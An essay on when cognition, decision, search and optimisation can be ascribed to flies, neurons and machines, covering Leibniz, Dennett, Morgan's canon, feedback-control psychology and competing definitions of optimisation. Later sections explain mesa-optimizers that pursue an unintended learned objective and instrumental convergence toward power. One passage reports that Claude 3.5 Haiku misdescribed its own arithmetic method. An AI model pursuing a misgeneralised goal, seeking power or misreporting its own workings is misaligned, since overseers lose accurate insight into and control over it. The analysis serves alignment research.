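García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, objects that Figdor's argument assumes what it needs to prove. The researchers in the fly study took it for granted that flies make decisions and asked how a mutation affected the process. Figdor herself says that the study did not aim to show that flies decide. If we already know that they do, a good model can explain how, but its simplicity cannot establish that they decide. Figdor answered that scientists are entitled to make this assumption when they extend a model. In *Reply to Figdor* (2020), García Rodríguez agrees, but says that a philosopher who asks whether the word applies to flies cannot simply borrow the scientists' assumption.

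He suggests that cognition has no single essence and that things count as cognitive if they have some of an open-ended set of features, such as flexible behaviour, concepts or conscious feelings. Humans are typical cases, unlike bacteria. This avoids an arbitrary boundary, but it could easily include too much. One feature on his list is that a mathematical model of cognition fits the thing, so unless he restricts the list to living things or requires several features together, the speck of dust counts as cognitive.

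The evidence that flies decide is stronger than Figdor implies, because DasGupta and colleagues did more than fit a curve. When they reduced the activity of FoxP in one small group of neurons, or made the same neurons less excitable, the flies became slow to choose, like the mutants. This suggests that the model's rising quantity corresponds to something in the fly's brain that gathers information about the odour and leads to a choice. The speck's position, by contrast, carries no information that the speck then acts on. To make an equally strong case for a plant or an amoeba, researchers would have to find a similar quantity inside it and show that changing that quantity changes the choice.

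## How does a narrow definition hide a real case?

When DasGupta and colleagues interfered with a small group of neurons in fruit flies, the flies took longer to choose between odours. Nobody thinks that any one of those neurons makes the choice. A researcher who looked for a decision inside a single neuron would find only a cell that becomes more or less likely to fire. If she concluded that the fly does not decide, she would be making the old mistake of assuming that a whole cannot do what none of its parts can do alone.

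### Inspecting the parts

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714), in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*. Leibniz imagines a machine built to think, sense and perceive. He then enlarges it, keeping the same proportions, until a visitor can walk into it like a windmill. Inside, the visitor finds only parts pushing one another and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

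A visitor on the same tour would also miss things that machines certainly do. Leibniz had designed a calculating machine that could multiply. A visitor to an enlarged version of it would again find only parts pushing one another, because the whole machine does the multiplying rather than any single gear.

In a simpler example, we can prove that each part lacks an ability that the whole has. Take a unit, a much simplified neuron, with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold, *t*. Suppose we want it to fire when exactly one input is 1. It must then meet four conditions:

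*w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, and 0 ≤ t.*

The first two conditions imply that *w₁ + w₂* is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so the third condition fails. No single unit of this kind can detect when exactly one input is 1, whatever its weights, but three of them together can. The first fires if at least one input is 1, the second fires if both are, and the third fires if the first does and the second does not. Someone who tested the units one at a time would correctly find that none of them can do this alone, but would be wrong to conclude that the network can't.

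Some inferences from parts to wholes are valid. If no part of a machine contains copper, the machine contains no copper. But this kind of inference fails for properties that depend on how the parts are connected, and on most accounts thinking and planning are such properties.

A defender of Leibniz could reply that we can work out from the gears why the machine multiplies correctly, but not why a machine should see red. Panpsychists say the same about neurons. The reply is somewhat persuasive about experience, but much less so about cognitive capacities, many of which we can explain the way we explain multiplication.

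Scholars disagree about how Leibniz's own argument works. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it depends on unity. A perceiver represents many things at once in a single "I", so it must be truly one thing. Matter is infinitely divisible, and nothing divisible is truly one, so matter cannot perceive. Someone who accepts these premises denies that the machine is a whole, so she is not really reasoning from simple parts to a simple whole. But it is hard to see why a capacity must belong to something indivisible. The three units can tell one input from two even though we could take them apart.

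### Ever less clever subsystems

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett offered a general account of how simple parts can add up to something intelligent. He wanted to avoid explaining intelligence by a homunculus, a little man in the brain who does the understanding, since we would then need to explain how the little man understands. Dennett recalls in *Competition in the brain* (2008) that he replaced the little man with a committee. A programmer divides a task among several subsystems, divides each of their tasks among less clever subsystems, and continues until the remaining ones need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do.

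Suppose a program has to work out whether Oslo or Rome is further north. One subsystem recognises that the question is about latitude, another retrieves the figures 59.9 and 41.9, a third picks the larger, and a fourth puts the answer into words. The first subsystem's task still seems to require intelligence, so the programmer has to divide it again. The process can end because each subsystem needs less intelligence than the system it is part of.

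If Dennett is right, we should expect to find only very simple devices at the lowest level of an intelligent system. Finding them there is therefore no evidence that the system is unintelligent. It is no evidence of intelligence either, since a toaster also consists of simple devices. Anyone who claims that a system understands questions still has to show how its parts produce the answers, and nobody has yet done this for most of what the human brain does.

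Dennett still thinks his account is basically right, but he has changed his mind about neurons. A computer's circuits receive electric power however well they perform, but he now believes that neurons must compete for energy and raw materials, and that those that connect with others more effectively win. He says he had stopped dividing the mind into simpler parts one step too early. He says that if individual neurons are conscious, "then so is athlete's foot", but he is happy to ask what a neuron "wants".

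The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think that people who talk this way make the opposite error of attributing to the parts what belongs only to the whole. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, a review of their 2003 book, Schaal (2005) explains that scientists commit the fallacy when they apply to the brain psychological concepts that make sense only for whole animals. According to Bennett and Hacker, it is a mistake to say that a woman's brain decides or remembers, because only the woman does.

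Their warning is useful when the mental word explains nothing. If we say that a woman chose the cake because her brain chose it, we have only moved the choice inside her head. Dennett's method seems to escape this criticism. In *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, Balderas Rosas (2014) describes Dennett as applying the intentional stance to the brain by attributing increasingly simple psychological properties to it. For each attribution, the theorist must eventually replace the subsystem with something that needs no mental description.

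In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) say they aim to clarify scientists' concepts, not to offer rival theories. Metapsychology's book review *Neuroscience and Philosophy* reports that Dennett agrees with them that appealing to ordinary language is valuable but criticises most of the rest of their case. Figdor's chapter *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it do not accept it.

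Used as a general rule, their principle can be too narrow. If only whole animals can remember anything, then no computer can, and we know this without examining one. It seems better to be suspicious of inferences from the parts to the whole and from the whole to the parts. A rat may remember a maze although none of its neurons does, and its remembering the maze does not tell us which of its parts, if any, we should also describe as remembering it.

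### An idealised human as the standard

In 1894, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and Morgan had watched him learn to do it. Tony used to push his head between the railings in various places to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. After many repetitions, he went straight to the right spot. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

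Morgan's canon guards against ascribing too much to animals but not against ascribing too little. It also provides no test for when a lower explanation is no longer good enough. A determined sceptic can explain almost any behaviour by adding another learned association for each new situation. Morgan later wrote that the canon does not rule out a higher explanation if we have independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

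In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that people applying the canon often define a capacity by the human example, which they describe much too flatteringly. He calls this anthropofabulation, a combination of anthropocentrism and confabulation (making up a story about oneself and sincerely believing it). For instance, a critic might deny that Tony understood the latch because he didn't know how a lever works. But most people who open gates have never thought about levers either, and they may have learned much as Tony did, by pushing and pulling until something moved.

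Buckner recommends David Hume's rule that if people and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation should apply to both. Figdor followed a similar principle when she criticised some models of human decision-making for describing an idealised thinker. But this approach can go too far. If we describe human choice only as a quantity drifting towards a threshold, the speck of dust between two charged plates would also count as choosing.

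Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf extended Buckner's point to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024). They describe two mistakes. One is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. Psychologists already allow for this with children, who may fail a reasoning test because they did not understand the instructions. The other mistake is to dismiss a model's success because the model used a different method from ours.

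A narrow definition of "adding" can hide a real case of it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The model did add if "adding" means working out a sum from the numbers involved, but a definition that requires the schoolbook method would exclude what it did. The model described its method wrongly, but people also do this, so this error alone does not show that nothing was worked out.

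Differences in method still matter. A method that relies partly on estimates may fail on very long numbers, where someone who patiently carries digits would succeed. Testing longer numbers would show whether it does. It also makes sense to require the human method when judging whether a model is a good substitute for human subjects in a psychology experiment.

### Tasks that stop counting

People who build machines have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligent once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." By that standard, no machine could ever be intelligent, and testing one would be pointless.

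Some tasks, however, have turned out to need less intelligence than people expected. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't hold a conversation or do anything else that requires general intelligence. Hofstadter's prediction had failed, so it was reasonable to stop treating mastery of chess as a sign of general intelligence.

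Deep Blue succeeded at chess without general intelligence, which showed that chess did not require it. But Deep Blue still compared possible moves, and it would not have been reasonable to stop saying so. The complaint about shifting standards is justified when people withdraw the claim that a machine considered its options along with the claim that its task required general intelligence. They can guard against this by writing down, before a machine attempts a task, what they would conclude if it succeeded.

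### Fixing a word to one mechanism

A definition may also be too narrow because it requires a particular mechanism. Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* attributes organicism, the view that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours, to Block, who had made chauvinism a term of criticism. In 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that the language model LaMDA was sentient, Block pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. He thought it would be foolish to assume that this does not matter. His caution is sensible, but the systems we are sure about also all descend from fish, and few people think sentience requires that ancestry.

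*The Mind in the Wheel*, by the pseudonymous bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold, proposes that psychology should treat the mind as a collection of feedback controllers, which it calls governors. Its model is the thermostat, in which a comparator subtracts the set point from the measured temperature to produce an error signal, and the furnace brings that signal to zero. In this account, thirst works the same way. The brain measures the concentration of blood plasma and compares it with a reference value, about 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram in humans. The error signal is thirst, and drinking reduces it.

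They define an emotion as the error signal in a biological control system that drives behaviour, and they infer that the error signal must be whatever value successful behaviour drives towards zero. By this definition, hunger, thirst and needing to pee are emotions. Happiness isn't one, because people do not act to get rid of it. It occurs when a governor corrects an error, as when a thirsty person drinks.

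On this account, thirst explains why a cat walks to its bowl, an elephant digs a well and a person drives to a shop. Like McCarthy's descriptions of his heating, the account also distinguishes between ways a system can fail, such as a faulty sensor and a faulty comparator. In Clearer Thinking's *A new paradigm for psychology research* (2025), Slime Mold Time Mold tell the psychology podcast host Spencer Greenberg about sparrows that approach scattered breadcrumbs but stop some distance from the person who threw them. Two governors, one for hunger and one for fear, would produce this hesitation. The bloggers also derive a theory of personality from the idea that some people's governors are stronger than others'.

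Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, agrees enthusiastically with much of the part about personality. He thinks innate drives exist and feedback control is important in the brain. He cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found a feedback circuit for loneliness in rodents, which supports the idea that at least one social feeling works as the bloggers suggest. But he objects that they use one useful mechanism to explain everything. The brain doesn't need a single theory of this kind, just as nobody needs one theory to cover both the shoulder's ball-and-socket joint and how the kidney filters blood.

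Byrnes first objects that feedback in the brain includes more than systems with a set point and a comparator. AgRP/NPY neurons in the hypothalamus become more active when an empty stomach releases the hormone ghrelin, and less active in response to hormones from a full gut and from fat cells. They affect hunger, pain tolerance and how much heat the body produces. This is certainly feedback, but Byrnes can only loosely identify a set point or an error signal in it. He suggests looking up research on "settling points".

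A leaking tank shows the difference. Suppose water enters at a rate *q* and leaks out at a rate *k* times the depth. The depth settles where the two rates are equal:

*depth = q/k*

If the inflow *q* is 10 and *k* is 2, the depth settles at 5. If someone removes a bucketful, the depth returns to 5, although nothing in the tank stores that number. If the inflow rises to 12, the depth settles at 6. A controller with a set point of 5 would instead open a drain until the depth was 5 again. A biologist who defined feedback by its set point would have to say that the tank has no feedback, and might overlook bodily systems that work in the same way.

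### Anger, sadness and anxiety

Byrnes next objects to the bloggers' definition of an emotion as a signal that behaviour drives towards zero. Angry people do not generally act in ways that make them less angry. They tend to think of more reasons to be angry, just as sad people look for reasons to be sad and anxious people dwell on everything that could go wrong. The definition therefore seems to exclude anger, sadness and anxiety, even though the bloggers count anger and sadness as emotions.

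In the Clearer Thinking interview, the bloggers Slime Mold Time Mold admit that anger is one of the worst fits for their model, but suggest that it might be the error signal for a loss of social control. Greenberg replies that angry people often do things that make the other person angry too, until both are angrier than before. The bloggers answer that anger eventually goes to zero. This does not help them, because they also say that happiness fades, perhaps by half each day, so happiness would also pass a test that only requires a signal to reach zero eventually. Anger often fails if the test requires behaviour to drive the signal to zero.

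A better answer would be that a controller can work badly and still be a controller. The light-seeking machine that Rosenblueth and colleagues described swings further and further from its target, but it still moves to correct an error. Anger might similarly be a signal that usually leads people to remove a threat but sometimes leads to a pointless quarrel. To support this, the bloggers would need evidence about how often angry behaviour reduces whatever provoked it.

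They could also save the definition by finding an error to fit each case. Byrnes applies this approach to their claim that we feel good when an error is corrected. Eating a brownie sundae might correct a shortage of sugar, but laughing at a joke would have to correct a shortage of laughter, and injecting heroin a shortage of heroin. The word "error" then adds nothing to the claim. Greenberg makes a related point about the ancient astronomers who explained the planets' motions by adding circles to circles. Their method could fit almost any repeating path, so its success was weak evidence of how planets really move.

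The bloggers reply that a paradigm can't be disproven, and that one should judge it by whether it leads to good questions. This is a fair defence of a research programme, but it does not show that emotions are error signals. The bloggers say they would not be disappointed if a century of research found nothing cybernetic in the mind.

Planning is even harder to explain with simple governors. Byrnes says that he sometimes avoids drinking water now so that he won't need to pee later. His bladder is not full when he does this, so the relevant governor has no error to correct, and it is unclear why it should influence him. The bloggers could answer that a governor may make predictions, since they allow for a thermostat that turns on the furnace before a blizzard arrives. But a governor that predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses between them is planning, and calling it a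 thermostat hides this.

Byrnes argues that the bloggers make the same oversight about artificial intelligence when they claim that instrumental convergence is not a problem for cybernetic agents. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same useful means, such as money or power. Byrnes asks us to imagine that a mob boss has credibly threatened to murder Joe's children in exactly ten years. Joe will save money for guards, befriend the police chief, take care to stay alive, and avoid anything that might make him care less about his children. If the bloggers are right about people, Joe is made of governors, yet he pursues a distant goal by every useful means he can find. As with the mill, we cannot infer what the whole can do from a list of its simple parts.

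### What strict definitions are good for

A strict definition can be useful even if it excludes real cases, because people can discover that it does. Greenberg disagrees with the bloggers about anger but praises them for making claims precise enough to argue about. If they had defined an emotion as any inner state that matters to an animal, no observation of angry people could have counted against them. Byrnes has an even stricter standard for saying that a particular innate drive exists. He wants a hypothesis detailed enough to connect the drive to specific brain circuits, and he thinks the research on hunger and loneliness meets this standard.

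Strict definitions also make it harder to be misled by appearances. Morgan's canon prompted people to ask how his dog Tony had learned to open the gate, which was a better question than whether Tony looked as though he understood it. Anyone who had already assumed that opening a gate requires understanding would have had no reason to ask how Tony learned to do it.

Slime Mold Time Mold defend their new use of "emotion" by comparing it to the change in the meaning of "planet". Before Copernicus, the sun and moon were called planets and the earth was not. Afterwards the earth was called a planet, the sun a star and the moon a satellite. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the new planets all orbit the sun, and it is not yet clear that hunger and anger share a property as important.

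But the example also shows that a narrow term can be harmless. Astronomers remained interested in the sun after they stopped calling it a planet. Similarly, the bloggers deny that happiness is an emotion, but still suggest that it signals to people when to continue what they are doing and when to try something new. Someone who defines search strictly can also say that a trained neural network does not search, as long as she does not conclude that it cannot pursue a goal.

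## What should count as search or optimisation in a machine?

A satellite navigation program clearly searches for a route, because programmers wrote the search and can point to the code that does it. A trained neural network is harder to judge. Training adjusts its millions or billions of numerical settings until it performs well, but the people who run the training do not choose the method the network ends up using. Researchers have to examine the network to find out whether it compares several options before it answers, and they must first decide what would count as comparing options.

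*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. Much of the later discussion starts from this definition. Training meets it, because training searches through possible settings of the network for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. If the resulting network also meets the definition, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they take to mean "below", and they call the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. They mean only that the network runs a search, not that it contains a smaller agent.

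They worried that the two objectives might differ. Suppose we reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The network might learn to search for routes to red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would then find efficient routes to the furniture instead of the doors.

### Why bottle caps don't count

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan gives a well-known counterexample to definitions on which a system optimises for something if there is much more of that thing than there would be if the system did not exist or behaved at random. A capped bottle keeps far more of its water than an uncapped one, so under such a definition the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. Filan, who credits the example to his fellow researcher Abram Demski, thinks this is wrong because the cap is a rigid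 object and whoever designed it did the optimising.

Filan concedes that the example isn't very compelling, since one could exclude anything easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimiser. This reply does not apply to his other example, a man's liver. The liver is complicated and hard to describe, and the man would earn nothing without it, but it would be odd to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

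The same type of definition can also be too narrow, as Filan later noticed. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use to question whether a person is responsible only for what she could have avoided doing. Suppose a chess program plays for a team, and an equally good program is ready to replace it if it breaks down. The team would win just as many games without the first program, so by this definition that program isn't optimising for winning, even if it examines millions of positions before every move.

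Hubinger and colleagues concluded that whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. They allow that we can infer a "behavioural objective" for anything by asking what goal would explain its behaviour. For a bottle cap, the objective might score 1 if the cap does whatever it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Every object satisfies an objective of that kind, so it is as uninformative as the desire Dennett imagined for his lectern.

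They also exclude most image classifiers, as well as plants, which follow rules that evolution selected in advance. In each case, something else did the searching. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of AI, illustrates the point with Deep Blue. IBM's engineers wanted fame and promotion, while Deep Blue searched through chess moves. It would be a mistake to think that the engineers searched the moves or that Deep Blue wanted them to be famous.

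One reader objected to Filan that optimisers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how a thing works. The reader's example was bubbles in boiling water, which grow, split and die much as bacteria do, but which we understand too well to think of as agents. Filan replied that he can completely understand a standard algorithm for choosing among uncertain options, and it still seems to him to be optimising. He wanted a definition that people could apply to a program's source code without running the program. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that he knew of no such definition. *Defining optimization*, a summary of a research programme on the theory of agents, likewise says that researchers have not yet accepted any formal definition, and that even a formal one might not settle particular cases in practice.

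### Why training might produce a network that searches

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the number of remaining options in half. Choosing one option out of eight therefore takes three bits. To perform well in any environment, something has to supply a certain number of bits, but either the training process or the trained network can do so. They offer a simple model of how the work might be divided:

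*optimisation per situation = (P − f(x))/N + x*

Here *P* is the optimisation available from training, *N* is the number of different situations the network must handle, and *x* is the amount of search the network itself does in each one. Training a network to do this much search uses *f(x)* of *P*. The remaining optimisation must be spread over all *N* situations, but the network can apply all of its own search to its current situation.

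Suppose *P* is 100 and, purely for illustration, that *f(x)* is *x*².

| Number of situations | Best amount of search | Optimisation per situation | The same without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 100.25 bits | 100 bits |
| 10 | 5 bits | 12.5 bits | 10 bits |
| 100 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1 bit |

With one situation, search hardly helps. With a hundred, it pays to spend the whole of training on producing a network that searches.

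In their model, Hubinger and colleagues assume that every situation needs a completely different response, which they admit is questionable. A driver who learns to brake gently on one icy road can do so on all the others. When situations are this similar, the bits that training uses on one also help with the rest, so search has less of an advantage than the table suggests.

Other training pressures can favour search or work against it. A network that memorises the route through a maze with a thousand junctions has to store a thousand turns, whereas a program that can solve any maze may be quite short. Training that favours simple networks therefore favours search. But search takes time, so training that favours fast networks favours heuristics, which are learned rules that map a situation directly to a response. For example, a few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly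 without any search.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that the strict definition excludes much more than bottle caps. A plant achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings without any obvious representation of a target. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track an aircraft. But suppose it steers by a formula, turning three degrees for every degree the direction of the aircraft shifts. It never compares possible courses, so by the strict definition it has no goal. Demski is not sure how real missiles work, but his objection does not depend on it.

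He splits Hubinger and colleagues' single category into two, selection and control. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is, and try again, and only its final choice matters. His main example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tests the result. A control process, such as the missile's, gets only one attempt, and each decision affects both the outcome and the options available later.

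Control is harder to measure than selection. We can measure selection by comparing the final choice with a random choice from the same options. For a missile, we have to decide which other paths were possible, what an unguided missile would have done, and often what the goal was. Chis-Ciure and Levin had to make similar decisions when they calculated the search efficiency of amoebas.

Demski tries several ways of making the distinction precise and finds exceptions to each of them.

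- *Selection gets perfect feedback.* Chess programs usually can't find out how good a move really is and have to estimate it, but they still select. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- *In selection, earlier choices do not affect how good later ones are.* Consider a gambler facing several slot machines whose odds she doesn't know. The odds stay the same whatever she does, but Demski still considers this a control problem, because she wins or loses real money with every pull.
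- *Selection is only about the final result, while control is about every result along the way.* This is the version he likes best, but evolution doesn't fit it. Evolution is a selection process, yet every generation has to survive.

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program has to play one game well, which is a control problem, but it selects each move from many possible ones. Engineers often use selection to design controllers, for example by training a neural network to control a robot. And a clever search algorithm has to choose which option to test next without wasting time, which is a control problem.

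Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system, though he admits he is still somewhat confused. The suggestion fits the chess program very well. But if control is only a viewpoint, calling something a controller tells us nothing about it, because we can look at anything from outside and ask how well it does. He thinks someone could invent a measure of control that gives bottle caps a very low score and complicated feedback systems a high one. That would solve the problem, but he does not provide such a measure.

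### Returning to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system by its behaviour alone. Such a system tends to move from any of a large set of starting conditions (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target conditions, and continues to do so even if disturbed on the way.

His simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the square root of 2:

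*new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)*

If the guess is 1, the next is 1.004, and the guesses gradually approach 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, the next guess is 4.54, and the program works its way back to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important number in this way. Flint writes that the starting guess can be any number, but from −1 the program settles on −1.414, and from 30 its guesses swing further and further from zero. These exceptions do not undermine his definition, because he also says that every basin of attraction has an edge.

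A tree counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition because it still grows towards its full size if someone cuts off a branch or moves the soil around, and it may regrow even if someone cuts through the trunk. A satellite does not count, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle with a cap on does not count either. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. Flint also excludes a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass. If a disturbance halfway through leads to the wrong name, nothing corrects the mistake, even though the network reduces millions of possible images to a few names.

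Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies as optimisation, as does a marble in a bowl, because he thinks systems differ in how much disturbance they can overcome. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. *The Road to Wanting* is stricter. On its account, a rock that rolls downhill shows nothing like wanting, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, although the differences between systems are a matter of degree.

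Flint adds another measure, retargetability. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make the robot take the ball somewhere else and overcome obstacles just as well. No tiny change can redirect the ball alone in this way. A tree falls in between, because someone would have to alter the DNA in all its cells to give it leaves of a different shape.

Flint applies the word "optimizing" only to whole systems. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that optimises a man's income, just as it is a mistake to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. That may be true of livers and trees, but it is less helpful to an engineer deciding whether to release a trained network, since she can examine the network but not the whole world in which it will operate.

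### Searching a map

John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, distinguishes searching the world (the territory) from searching a model of it (the map). Suppose we have a pile of rocks and want the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. We can pick up each rock in turn, use a balance to reject it if it is heavier than the reference weight, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. Or we can weigh all the rocks, type the results into a spreadsheet, and follow the same procedure with the numbers. The algorithm is the same, but the first method searches the territory and the second searches the map. Wentworth places thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill in the territory group, and Google Maps and people making plans in the map group.

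A map takes effort to make, but we can make it before we know what we will need it for. With 1,000 rocks, the balance method may take nearly 2,000 comparisons, and we have to start again if someone changes the reference weight. As one reader pointed out, if we have already sorted the rocks by weight, we need only about ten comparisons for each new reference weight. The spreadsheet would also let us find the lightest rock, or several rocks that together weigh five kilograms. But maps introduce new errors, because we may mistype a weight or forget which rock it belongs to. A map of weights also doesn't help if we later need to choose a rock by some other property, such as its beauty.

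Other readers doubted that the distinction is real, because a spreadsheet is also a physical thing and the only difference may be where the information is. Even if so, the location matters, because a system can use stored information for a goal it did not have when it collected it. A better objection is that many cases are mixed. Someone looking for an ice cream stand may follow the map on her phone to the park and then look around, checking the phone again if she thinks she has gone too far.

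Wentworth thinks people usually have his distinction in mind when they contrast selection with control. Evolution is an exception. It selects among options, but it tests them by producing actual organisms, so its search takes place in the territory.

Even a search in a map need not list complete options and score them. A general-purpose search can take any problem in some wide class, together with a goal, and return a plan that achieves it. A woman planning a trip from Leeds to Tokyo notices that she will have to fly, looks for flights, and only then works out how to reach the airport, without comparing thousands of complete routes. Most human planning would not count as search if the definition required generating and scoring whole routes. But if it required only a method that gives good answers, it would include solving x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 by adding the equations to get 2x = 14, which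 doesn't involve trying out any values of x. A useful definition must be somewhere between these two, and researchers disagree about where.

### Steering without search

The AI researcher Leo Gao uses the term "consequentialist models" for trained models that reliably bring about certain outcomes in the world despite some interference. This class is wider than mesa-optimizers because it includes models that don't search. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. With the search switched off, the network still chooses moves that lead to victory, however hard a typical human opponent tries to prevent it. Gao would even include a huge table that stores the best response to every situation. He sees no sharp boundary between a large enough collection of heuristics and something that really reasons.

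Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly recommends considering how powerfully something steers events towards a narrow range of outcomes before asking what mechanism does the steering. In the same way, we can measure the work an engine does before we look inside it. This is good advice for deciding which systems deserve attention, but it is less useful for predicting what they will do in new conditions, which can depend on the mechanism. For example, a petrol engine and an electric motor may be equally powerful, but the petrol engine will stop if it runs out of air.

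*Optimization*, a glossary entry that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes optimisation as a viewpoint we adopt when we can easily predict an outcome by supposing that something forced events towards a target. We do this when we predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a game of chess. This viewpoint is close to Dennett's intentional stance. But the entry also says that an optimisation process reaches improbable outcomes by searching for actions and plans, which is a claim about structure. Carlsen fits both descriptions, but a missile that steers by formula fits only the first.

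### Eight systems compared

The table applies these definitions to eight systems. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that the definition's proposer gave for that case or a very similar one. The other verdicts are applications of the definitions. The lookup table in the sixth row stores the best action for every situation a robot might meet.

| System | Internal search for a represented objective (Hubinger) | Selection or control (Demski) | Returns to a target (Flint) | Map or territory (Wentworth) | Consequentialist (Gao) |
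|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No† | Neither† | No† | Neither | No |
| Thermostat | No | Control† | Yes, with its room and furnace | Territory† | Yes, weakly† |
| Plant | No† | Control† | Yes† | Territory | Yes |
| Guided missile | No, if it steers by formula | Control† | Yes | Territory† | Yes |
| Image classifier | Not usually† | Neither | No† | Neither | No |
| Lookup table | No† | Control | Yes, with the robot | Territory | Yes† |
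| Route planner | Yes† | Selection | Only with a driver | Map† | Only with a driver |
| Chess program | Yes† | Both† | Yes, during a game | Map | Yes |

Gao uses his term for trained models, so that column shows whether each system steers outcomes in the way he describes. The route planner and the chess program are optimizers in the strict sense but not mesa-optimizers, because programmers wrote their searches.

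The strict definition includes some systems that the behavioural ones exclude, as well as excluding some that they include. A route planner that prints directions and switches itself off has searched, but it does nothing if the driver takes a wrong turn. To be part of a system that returns to a target, it needs someone to follow its directions and ask for new ones after a mistake. The lookup table never searches, but it may control the robot perfectly.

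### Twenty bits

Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how improbable the result would have been without it. If all the outcomes are equally likely to begin with, then

*bits = log₂(possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)*

Suppose an office has twenty rooms, each with its own heater and thermostat. One morning some rooms are cold and others are warm, so exactly one combination of on and off is right for the heaters. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the thermostats produce the right one. Together they supply log₂(1,048,576) = 20 bits of optimisation.

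A robot in a building might have to turn left or right at each of twenty junctions, with only one sequence of turns leading to the exit. It studies a floor plan, works out the sequence and follows it. It has picked one sequence out of 1,048,576, so it too has supplied 20 bits.

The count doesn't distinguish between them, and it gives an even worse result for the bottle cap. If each of a thousand water molecules had an even chance of escaping from an open bottle, a cap that kept them all in would score 1,000 bits.

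One real difference is whether the choices depend on one another. Whether the heater in room 7 should be on has nothing to do with room 8, and if one thermostat breaks, the other nineteen rooms are still comfortable. Someone without thermostats could find the right combination in twenty tests, by switching on each heater and seeing whether that room needed it. The robot's turns do depend on one another, because a wrong turn at the seventh junction makes the thirteen after it useless. If the robot had no floor plan and learned only at the end whether it had reached the exit, it would need about 524,000 attempts on average.

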